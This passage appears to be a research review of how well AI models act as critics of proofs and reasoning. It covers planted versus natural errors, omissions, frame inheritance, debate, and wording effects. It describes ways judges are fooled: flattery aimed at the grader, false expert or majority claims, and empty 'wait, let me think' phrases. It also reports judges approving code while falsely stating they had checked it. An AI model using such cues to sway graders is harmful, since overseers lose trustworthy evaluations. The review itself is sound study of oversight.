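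In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested critics on 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts had labeled the proofs to separate fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. Kong and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b to compare each critic's explanation with the experts' analysis, and its judgments agreed with human assessments 97% of the time.

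In the table, "error identified" is the share of flawed work for which the critic found the right error. Pandit and colleagues count an error as identified if the critic names the first wrong step, which they test in a separate run with its own prompt. Kong and colleagues count it if the critic rejects the proof and its explanation matches the experts'.

| Test | Critic | Flawed work accepted | Error identified | Sound work rejected |
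|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 6.3% | 62.7% | 14.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 52.5% | 19.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 49.4% | 11.9% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 35.4% | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 25.9% | 2.4% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
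| | GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 50.8% | 33.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 32.0% | 4.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

The newer critics' worse figures don't show that critics got worse. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly, and left out proofs that were easy to judge either way. GPT-5.5's 27% miss rate is for proofs selected this way, and would presumably be lower on an ordinary batch of model-written proofs. Stronger models have also come out since July.

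Even so, the critics have difficulty catching errors without also rejecting correct work. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected hardly any valid proofs but accepted most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught nearly three quarters of the invalid proofs but rejected a fifth of the valid ones. The hardware critics mostly erred towards rejection. Whether critics are too lenient or too harsh therefore depends on the material and on how the question is asked.

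The gap between how often critics reject a flawed proof and how often they reject it for the right reason is also much larger than in hardware. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a matching explanation for only 55%. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed Olympiad solutions and named the first wrong step in 63%. Some of these misses are harmless because a critic that objects to a later wrong step has still found an error, but a mathematician who wants to repair the proof needs to know where it first goes wrong.

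How many errors a critic catches also depends on which model wrote the solution. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 62% of the wrong steps in its own solutions but only 25% of those in solutions by Gemini or GPT-5, which were both better at the problems. Results on natural errors from a weak model will therefore tend to overstate how well a critic would check a strong one. The hardware comparison calls for the same caution because its real bugs came from fairly old and modest models.

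### Visible seams and errors that fit

A simple edit makes the altered step clash with the text around it. Yee and colleagues measured how much this clash helps GPT-4 recover from an error. They changed a number in a correct GPT-4 solution, had GPT-4 continue from there and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. When the altered number contradicted a correct copy earlier in the solution, GPT-4 recovered in 95% to 99% of cases across four sets of problems. When the number was newly calculated, GPT-4 recovered in 74% to 79%. When the same wrong number appeared in two places, recovery fell to between 26% and 54%.

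In this experiment GPT-4 was completing a solution, not acting as a critic, and it often reached the right answer without acknowledging any error. But the experiment isolates the effect of evidence in the text well, because the alterations were equally small throughout. GPT-4 recovered much less often when the text contained less evidence against the wrong number and more evidence for it.

Later lines usually agree with a natural error because the model that made the mistake goes on to build on it. In one solution from Pandit and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point, then matched the coefficients of two polynomials as if it held everywhere. The coefficients follow from that assumption, so a reader who checks only that each line follows from the last will find nothing wrong. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the critic, accepted the step without mentioning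 the assumption.

Someone who plants errors carefully can hide signs of the edit and discard the errors that a critic finds, as Xi and colleagues did for *FLAWS*. Errors made this way can be harder to catch than natural ones. OpenAI's contractors planted errors that human reviewers caught less often than natural ones. The planted proofs in Trojan-Bench may also be harder, since one Qwen model agreed with experts far less on those than on proofs with natural errors. OpenAI also trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code, and small models struggled, which suggests that the contractors left few obvious traces.

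Whether planted errors are harder to catch depends mostly on how people planted them and which natural errors they chose for comparison. One-token edits are easier to catch than the bugs that models write, at least in short hardware modules, so a low miss rate on them is weak evidence that a critic can be trusted with a model's own work. A matched test would be feasible in mathematics. Kong and colleagues have already had models repair their own failed proofs using experts' suggestions. Researchers could plant a new error in each repaired proof and compare it with the original failure, which would keep the problem, the style and most of the length the same.

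## Which wrong steps escape, and what more reasoning changes

Some wrong steps are much harder to catch than others, and much of the difference comes from what a critic has to do to catch them. For example, an attempt to solve the equation $x(x-5)=2x$, whose solutions are 0 and 7, can go wrong in at least four ways.

| What the critic must do | Wrong step |
|---|---|
| Recompute | From $x-5=2$, the solution concludes that $x=8$ |
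| Compare with an earlier line | The second line copies the right-hand side as $3x$ |
| Recall a fact | The solution relies on a rule that every quadratic has two different real roots |
| Notice that something is missing | The solution divides both sides by $x$, gets $x=7$ and stops, losing the root $x=0$ |

Recomputing won't reveal the lost root, because $x-5=2$ gives $x=7$, 7 satisfies the equation, and no line conflicts with another. The critic has to check the case $x=0$, which the solution never mentions. The broken USAMO proof that leaves out why $n^k$ has no further digits in base $2n$ has the same kind of flaw.

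Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used similar categories in *LSR-Ben* for natural errors in science and logic problems. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution as a miscalculation, a conflict with the problem's own facts, false outside knowledge, or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The last category covers ordinary bad inferences as well as missing steps. Miscalculations made up 47% of first errors in chemistry but only 5% in biology, where false knowledge accounted for 44%. In all five kinds of logic problem, more than 80% of first errors were conclusions that didn't follow. A critic that catches miscalculations but is poor at catching other errors could therefore look strong or weak depending on the subject.

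### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

The most direct comparison of these error types comes from outside mathematics. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, revised 2026), Park, Deng and colleagues tested people and models on moral judgements about everyday scenes. Each of 400 scenarios paired an image with a short text. GPT-4V wrote two chains of step-by-step reasoning for each scenario, one leading to the verdict labelled correct in the source benchmark and one to the opposite verdict. GPT-5.2 and two human annotators screened the 800 chains for errors before any editing.

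Park and colleagues then left some scenarios' chains clean and planted one error in each of the others. A model identified the sentences that mattered most to the verdict. The researchers made omissions by deleting one of these sentences and smoothing the text around the gap. They made contradictions by rewriting a sentence to deny its main claim, so that it clashed with the rest of the chain. They made inventions by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. Two annotators checked 120 of the edited chains and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

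Each of 800 online workers read one chain and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Six vision-language models, which read images as well as text, did the same task: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions. The table gives the results for people and for a model judge using three different prompts.

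| | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Model, asked only whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, given definitions of the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, also told to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

With the plain question, the model flagged 31% of chains with an omission and 20% of clean ones, so its verdict was a weak indicator of whether anything was missing. Defining the error types raised omission detection to 79% without adding false alarms. Telling the model to look for missing premises helped it catch another 11% of omissions, but also made it reject half of the clean chains and catch fewer of the other errors. That instruction is worth adding only if missed omissions are much worse than false alarms.

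The six-model comparison used the plain question to match what the people saw, so Park and colleagues treat its detection rates as a lower bound on what the models can do. The definitions help a lot, but whoever writes the prompt must already know which kinds of error to expect.

Asking again helped much less. On 50 chains of each kind, with five separate calls per chain, individual calls caught contradictions every time and inventions 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. Park and colleagues describe omission detection as unstable, but the consistency of the failures may matter more. If every omission had had the same 28.4% chance of being caught on each call, five calls would have caught about 81% of them at least once, but they caught only 42%.

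Some of these omissions may not deserve detection, because a reader could reasonably consider the unstated premise too obvious to mention. The two models that screened the clean chains disagreed mainly about subtle omissions. The same doubt applies to the finding that omissions were the most common error in the six models' own unedited reasoning. GPT-5.2 labelled those chains using the prompt with definitions, and in one test it marked 23% of its own chains as flawed. That kind of prompt also produced false alarms on 20% of clean chains, so many of the errors found in the unedited reasoning could be false alarms too.

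People's answers also depended on whether the verdict looked right. Among readers of clean chains, 4% reported an error when the chain reached the benchmark's verdict and 27% when it reached the opposite one. Detection of omissions also rose, from 31% to 48%, when the chain reached the opposite verdict. Part of that rise probably reflects disagreement with the conclusion rather than closer reading of the steps. Readers who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as readers of clean chains did.

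Readers were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. Park and colleagues changed a few words in each chain to make it sound hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). With hedged wording, 50.4% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. In a regression that controlled for the type of error, confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% relative to neutral wording. It made no clear difference to how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

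These averages seem to include the clean chains, since detection averaged 58% across the three types of flawed chain in the main results. Some of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably made people miss some real errors. Park and colleagues ran the tone test only on people, so it doesn't show whether confident wording affects model critics the same way.

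### Missing steps in mathematics

Critics of mathematical work also miss omissions, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four models worked solutions to school word problems and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions lacked a required calculation, and others contained an invented supporting fact. The models, which had about 2 to 26 billion parameters, accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a missing calculation.

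The smallest Qwen model called nearly everything valid, so its result is weak evidence about omissions. The largest model, Gemma-4-26B, rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a missing calculation, compared with 2% of intact solutions. This fits Park and colleagues' results, since an invented fact is on the page for a critic to object to. But Madiraju asked whether the answer followed, and it still follows when the only thing missing is a multiplication that any reader can supply. Accepting such a solution is often defensible, so Gemma's 95% acceptance rate for solutions with a missing calculation doesn't measure how often it misses invalid reasoning.

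*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to check whether a solution's reasoning justified its answer, and examined cases where this check disagreed with a stronger model. In ten solutions, the check accepted a proof that left out an important step. In two, it was too strict and rejected arguments that reused the same pattern of reasoning several times. The numbers are small, but the check's errors in these cases were mostly missed gaps, which it was specifically meant to catch.

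A gap in a solution is less of a problem for a model that has to continue the solution than for one that only judges it. Madiraju took a partial solution, either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one, and had Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model in the study, finish the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion and 35% of the time after a wrong value. It flagged only about a third of the wrong values, although it could have checked them against the problem. To finish the problem, the model had to work out a deleted value, but it could continue from a wrong one without checking it. A critic can reach a verdict without working out the missing value.

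### Checking a solution on its own terms

A critic can check a solution extensively and still miss an error if it relies on the solution to decide what needs checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) call this frame inheritance in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge accepts the proposer's rule, or its way of breaking up the problem, and checks the answer against that instead of against the original problem.

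Their clearest cases come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives several examples of an input grid and its output grid, and the solver must infer the rule that turns input into output and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, compared rows of the proposed output with the rows the rule would produce. They matched, and it approved the answer, which was wrong in 165 cells. The puzzle's third example contradicted the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on it.

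This failure differs from missing an arithmetic slip because every comparison the judge made was correct. Rechecking the same rows more carefully would only have increased the judge's confidence. To find the error, it had to go back to the examples and check whether the rule held there.

In the ARC puzzles, 89–100% of the judges' wrong approvals involved frame inheritance, depending on the models and the format. In the programming problems, the share was 9–51% with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, while gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B mostly repeated another model's claims as though they had checked them. In 35–70% of the wrong approvals in programming, the judge ran only test cases that had already appeared in the exchange.

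Claude Opus assigned the labels behind these shares, and no person checked them. The labelling prompts also differed depending on whether the judge's verdict was right, which could bias Opus towards finding faults in the wrong verdicts. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the worked transcripts show that the failure does occur.

#### What a second opinion changes

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. In their baseline, the strong model proposes and defends an answer, and the weak model judges whether it is correct. In the debate version, a second instance of the strong model also reviews the answer and may agree or disagree with it. They tried five pairs of strong and weak models, three on programming problems and two on ARC puzzles.

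The judge's score, which, like PRMBench's, averages two F1 values, improved by 7 to 16 points with three of the pairs. Most of the improvement came from approving fewer wrong answers. Wrong approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts for Gemini 3 Flash and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5.

One programming problem shows what the second model can contribute. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which a tree with every other node attached directly to the root achieves:

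$$n + \underbrace{1+\cdots+1}_{n-1} = 2n-1 .$$

The submitted program, however, rejected only sums below $n$. For three nodes it would accept 3 or 4, although the smallest possible sum is 5. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it traced the problem's three sample inputs and one trivial case, found no fault and approved the program. After the reviewing model mentioned the lower bound, Qwen3.5-35B constructed a new input that exposed the bug.

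The other two pairs, judged by gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, gained nothing. Their reviewing models were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges also checked less when they had a review. gpt-oss-20b did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a review and 16–31% with one. In one case, the reviewing model correctly identified that a program failed when $n=0$. The judge wrote that the code handled $n=0$ separately, which it did not, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

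With only five pairs, it's hard to separate the effect of a better reviewing model from the effect of a judge that checks what it is told. Longer debates didn't help. For the three pairs that improved, the first objection had already given the judge something new to check, and adding a round of rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

Madiraju found that models were similarly ready to work with whatever a prompt supplies. In one test, a word problem gave no prices, but the question asked for a total in dollars. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it had no financial information. When the question instead added that Jones sold each item for three dollars, the model multiplied and answered 42. Across four models, such objections were 8 to 30 points less frequent when the added premise allowed a calculation. This isn't necessarily an error, since a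 person asking a question may stipulate a price. But the habit is risky for a critic, because its premises come from the solution it is reviewing.

### Errors inserted into a model's own reasoning

A reasoning model also acts as its own critic when it notices a mistake in its chain of thought and corrects it before answering. Researchers test this by changing a step and letting the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes, of which only the first resembles a critic's task: the model corrects the error openly, reaches the right answer without acknowledging the error, or carries the error through to a wrong answer.

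von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran this kind of test on nine open reasoning models. They chose 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each model's correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some were wrong steps or false facts written by another model. Others were harmless, such as a paraphrase, or irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The original model then continued from each altered chain eight times.

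Most models nearly always recovered. The table shows how often they solved the logic problems after one wrong step, inserted 30% of the way through their reasoning, and after five wrong steps with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each. The last column shows how much longer their reasoning became after a wrong step, compared with the original chain.

| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five | Change in length |
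|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | +32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% | +9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% | +20% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 91.4% | +18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% | +10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% | +14% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9% | 98.2% | +390% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | +9% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | +16% |

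A wrong step made most models' reasoning between a tenth and a third longer. Phi-4 is an exception, but its reasoning also became five times as long after a correct step from another model, so the extra length wasn't a response to the error. Irrelevant text lengthened reasoning more than wrong mathematics did. A Wikipedia paragraph added at least 53% to every model's reasoning and 665% to the smallest model's.

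These recovery rates probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes, because the model could already solve every problem and the reasoning before the inserted step was correct. Some inserted steps may also not have been errors. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number $N$ gives a number 12 less than nine times $N$. The paper's example of a wrong step restates this condition as $500+N=9N-12$, which is correct and gives the answer, 64, so a model that continues correctly from it has not recovered from an error.

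#### The role of doubt

After an inserted error, the models often wrote something like "wait, that's not right". To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a classifier label the 20 sentences after each change. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply after wrong or irrelevant insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in reasoning chains that went on to reach the right answer.

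Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model rewrote the reasoning so far, the new version expressed less doubt (in about 7% of sentences), and the original model continued at a similarly low rate (about 8%). Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it was supposed to preserve the content. Early paraphrases shortened the reasoning of several models by about 60%.

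von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of how models recover. The paraphrase results fit this, but they don't isolate doubt. A paraphrase rewrites everything up to the cut, while most of the other changes affect one step, and a model judged 2–8% of sampled paraphrases not to be equivalent to the original. The rewriting could also remove useful detail or put the model in an unfamiliar style.

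A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each change. Averaged across models, this raised the share of logic problems that a model solved in most of its attempts by less than one point after a wrong step, and by between 7 and 21 points after the opening of an unrelated train of thought. Most models were already close to perfect after wrong steps and had little room to improve, but the result gives no reason to think that prompting a model to hesitate will uncover many missed mathematical errors. "Wait" seems to help models notice that they have gone off topic more than it helps them find false statements.

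The model's ability mattered much more. When QwQ-32B continued a chain that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun, it solved 97% of problems in most attempts. When the small model continued a chain from QwQ, it solved 67%, hardly more than the 65% it solved with its own.

#### Silent recovery and natural errors

A right answer after an inserted error doesn't prove that the model could have pointed to the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started a model's reasoning with a false sum, such as $3+4=6$, and recorded both the conclusion of its reasoning and its final answer. In one example, DeepSeek's R1-32B carried the error through its reasoning and concluded that the answer was 20 dollars, but then gave the correct amount, 18 dollars, as its final answer.

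On altered school problems, three R1 models reached the correct final answer after a wrong conclusion in 55–78% of cases but openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error much more often, in 43% of school problems and 82% of harder ones.

Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors, but the model might instead solve the problem again when it writes the answer. They tested this second explanation by hiding the question and, separately, by making the answer begin with a reference to the preceding reasoning. Some silent recoveries remained in both tests. Whatever the mechanism, silent recovery would be of limited use to someone reading a critic's report, because the written reasoning contains no objection.

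Silent recovery was also much rarer when the errors were natural. On the unaltered school problems, the R1 models' reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 5.5–17.5% of cases, and only about 7–11% of those cases ended in a correct final answer. This is probably because a model that redoes its own faulty step tends to go wrong again, as Wu and colleagues' multiplication results suggested.

For models without special reasoning training, noticing the error seems to be the main obstacle. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined four such models and found that they mostly failed to recognise mistakes as they wrote, although uncertainty markers added from outside steered them away from wrong paths. Still, even when the models knew where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

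### When more reasoning helps

Training a model to reason does improve error detection on some tasks. Von Recum and colleagues also tested models on BIG-Bench Mistake, where a critic has to find the first wrong step in someone else's solution. The models included two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained for long reasoning and the other an ordinary instruction-following model. The table gives the share of solutions for which each version correctly identified that step, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for comparison.

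| Task | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Matching brackets | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Sorting words | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

Reasoning training made almost no difference on arithmetic and object tracking, where a critic can redo one small operation at a time and the ordinary model already did well. It helped substantially on the other three tasks. The very low score for sorting words might partly reflect trouble with the task format, but that is a less likely explanation for the 20-point gain on logical deduction. The benchmark doesn't separate missing steps from other errors, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning training helps critics catch omissions.

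Whether more reasoning helps varies by model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs at its default setting and again with high reasoning effort. Its average reasoning length rose from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400, and the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Its agreement with the reference grades on which proofs should pass stayed at 84%. Ten verdicts changed, but the improvements and the new mistakes cancelled out. On a different sample, gpt-oss-120b's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

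Perhaps gpt-oss-120b at minimal effort reasoned too little to follow the proofs, while Gemini at its default setting already reasoned enough. Past that point, extra reasoning can easily repeat the same check. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models spent far more of their steps on verifying and revising than on breaking problems down or making deductions. Most revisions didn't change whether the answer was correct. That would also fit Mahmud's hardware review, where turning on extended thinking barely changed Claude Haiku 5.5's results.

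Longer reasoning should help most when it leads a critic to do something new, such as test the case $x=0$ or try a proposed rule on another example. In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that strong judges missed more planted errors in research-level proofs than in Olympiad proofs. With more reasoning, the judges caught only some of the errors they had missed in the research-level proofs.

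## Persuasive and confident wording

Wording can also make a wrong step harder to catch. Such wording is often called fluent, a term that covers at least three things: smooth prose, expressed certainty, and empty signs of careful thought. A critic could resist one and be misled by another. The earlier mistake of dividing $x(x-5)=2x$ by $x$, which loses the root $x=0$, can illustrate all three.

| What "fluent" means | The same wrong step |
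|---|---|
| Smooth prose | Dividing both sides by $x$ gives $x-5=2$, and hence the only solution is $x=7$. |
| Expressed certainty | The factor $x$ obviously cancels, so the only solution is without doubt $x=7$. |
| Signs of careful thought | Dividing by $x$ gives $x=7$. Wait, let me think about that again. Yes, the only solution is $x=7$. |

None of these versions gives a reason for the step. A reason such as "we may divide because $x$ is positive" adds a claim that a critic can check. Several of the experiments below add such reasons, so their results reflect more than wording.

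To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would write the same wrong step in several ways, leave the rest of the solution unchanged and compare how often a critic accepts it. If $M_w$ is the miss rate with wording $w$ and $M_0$ the miss rate with plain wording, the effect is $M_w - M_0$. The researcher would also reword correct steps in the same ways. If confident wording makes the critic accept more correct steps as well as more wrong ones, the critic has become more lenient, which a stricter instruction might correct. If it accepts more wrong steps but no more correct ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.

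### Plain and persuasive support for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar test, but its 14 judges, which read images as well as text, assessed answers rather than steps. Each judge saw the same wrong answer alone and with different explanations. Relative to the answer alone, a plain explanation reduced the rejection rate by 12.7 points, a step-by-step one by 13.8 and a deliberately persuasive one by 12.5. Persuasive wording was therefore no more effective than a plain explanation. The judges seem to have responded to the apparent support for the answer, regardless of its style.

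An explanation with no supporting content had much less effect than a plausible one. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw them without an explanation, it accepted 10% with the empty explanation and 36–39% with a plausible one. The 10% is a useful baseline because it includes verdicts that changed only because the prompt looked different.

Models varied widely around these averages. Open models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often when the answers came with an explanation, and four of the six proprietary models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often, possibly because an explanation gives a capable judge more claims to check.

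*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests expressed certainty more directly by making one candidate answer sound more assertive and measuring how far verdicts move towards it. The effect depended heavily on the judging prompt. The probability of a verdict for the assertive answer rose by at most 0.02 with the most resistant prompt, by 0.04 to 0.11 with the baseline prompt, and by 0.08 to 0.14 with a prompt whose rubric rewarded qualities such as fluency and authority. The last result is unsurprising, since an assertive answer does better on such a rubric almost by definition. These figures also don't measure how often a judge accepts a wrong answer.

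Procedural phrases such as "let", "substitute" and "just need" were more common in the planted errors that OpenAI's o4-mini missed in *C2-Faith* (2026), while fractions, roots and sums were more common in those it caught. The phrases may not have misled the model, because a step made up of them may contain nothing for a critic to recompute, and o4-mini would perhaps have missed it in any wording.

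Remarks aimed at the grader, such as flattery or a claim of expert approval, can also raise scores. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that such remarks inflated average scores for wrong mathematics solutions by up to 8% in judges that were not reasoning models.

### Appeals to experts and majorities

Two studies from 2025 compared reasoning models with ordinary ones as judges. In both, the judges mostly chose between answers, so the studies don't measure whether a critic can find the wrong step in a solution.

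The earlier study, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to reason in the same way, against three ordinary models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. Half of the tasks were ten-option multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. In the other half, the judge had to pick the better of two answers, taken from four collections of answer pairs with a known preference.

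In one experiment, the researchers added a statement saying that an expert supported a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice questions before and after this change, with each reasoning model next to the ordinary model from the same family.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | Llama 3.3, ordinary | R1-Llama 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% | 41% → 29% | 57% → 38% |
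| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% | 40% → 20% | 40% → 38% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% | 69% → 52% | 61% → 29% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% | 76% → 70% | 71% → 45% |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted the false expert much better than DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a model can often work out the answer. In history and psychology, where a model mostly has to recall the answer, the two lost about the same amount. The reasoning version of Llama did worse than the ordinary one in three of the four subjects. Reasoning seems to protect a judge mainly when it produces an independent answer that the judge is confident in.

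Small differences in these results can't be relied on, because baseline scores varied a lot between experiments. Before any cue, the reasoning version of Llama scored from 37% to 57% in mathematics.

A false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer barely affected accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where the average fell by four points in mathematics and by two or less elsewhere. The claim lowered accuracy much more on the answer pairs. In the Emerton-DPO collection, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37% and DeepSeek-V3 from 70% to 25%. But the right answer in such a pair is the one with the recorded preference, so a statement about what most people prefer is relevant evidence, even when false. A judge has less reason to follow majority opinion in mathematics. The expert's backing had no such effect on the answer pairs, and average accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose from 66% to 74%.

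#### A phrase that imitates reflection

Wang and colleagues also noticed that DeepSeek-R1 tended to favour the second of two answers. On Emerton-DPO it was right 85% of the time when the correct answer came second and 60% when it came first. They suspected that the model treated earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models favoured the second one even more. They call this superficial reflection bias.

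DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model but showed the same pattern, so training a model to reason can't be the only cause. Its preference for the second answer was even stronger to begin with, at 93% against 39%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share some of the training data that causes the pattern.

#### What the remedies achieved

The study tried three changes to the prompt: a warning that named the cues, five worked examples of resisting a cue, and a general instruction to check for bias and correct it.

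| Cue and task | No remedy | Warning | Examples | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, answer pairs | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Expert, answer pairs | 64% | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| Expert, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

These are averages over the five models. The self-check helped most in chemistry, and the examples helped most on the answer pairs, which come from a collection called Truthy-DPO.

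With the majority cue, the examples raised accuracy on the answer pairs to 74%, which is suspiciously high because the same models had scored only 64% with no cue. Removing a bias should return a judge to its original accuracy, not raise it ten points higher. The cue always supported a wrong answer in these tests, and also in the printed examples for both cues. A model could have learned to treat popular or expert support as a sign that an answer is wrong, which would raise its score here but lower it when that support is correct. A fair test of these remedies would include cases where the cue supports the correct answer.

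### Fake reasoning and the THEATER benchmark

Several of the same researchers then focused on text that imitates reasoning. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning models and seven ordinary ones on a benchmark called THEATER. It takes 100 items from each of the same four subjects and four collections of answer pairs, and reduces every multiple-choice question to two options, one right and one wrong.

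Half of the cues are short phrases: a repeated "wait", "let me think", or a remark about having second thoughts. The phrase stands between the two options, and the wrong option always comes second. Besides accuracy, the study reports a robustness rate,

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{cue}}\right],$$

which is the share of items on which the model chose the same option with and without the cue. In the table, accuracy with a cue is the average over the three phrases.

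| Task | Ordinary: accuracy without → with cue | Reasoning: accuracy without → with cue | Ordinary: same choice | Reasoning: same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton pairs | 75% → 69% | 68% → 62% | 82% | 78% |
| Orca pairs | 77% → 67% | 68% → 62% | 86% | 81% |
| Python pairs | 78% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 88% | 85% |
| Truthy pairs | 65% → 56% | 63% → 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Mathematics | 86% → 83% | 81% → 79% | 90% | 87% |
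| Chemistry | 78% → 71% | 76% → 72% | 73% | 68% |
| History | 88% → 85% | 79% → 76% | 92% | 88% |
| Psychology | 92% → 91% | 90% → 88% | 95% | 92% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are more robust than reasoning models, which the last two columns support but the accuracy columns don't. Ordinary models lost an average of 7.3 points on the answer pairs and 3.5 on the four subjects, while reasoning models lost 5.1 and 2.6. The measures can disagree because the robustness rate counts every changed answer against a model, including a change from wrong to right. The researchers also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model would change some of its choices on a second run without any cue. If reasoning models vary more from run to run, they will look less robust even when the phrase has no effect. Accuracy matters more for a critic, and the accuracy columns give no sign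 that learning to reason makes a judge easier to fool with empty phrases.

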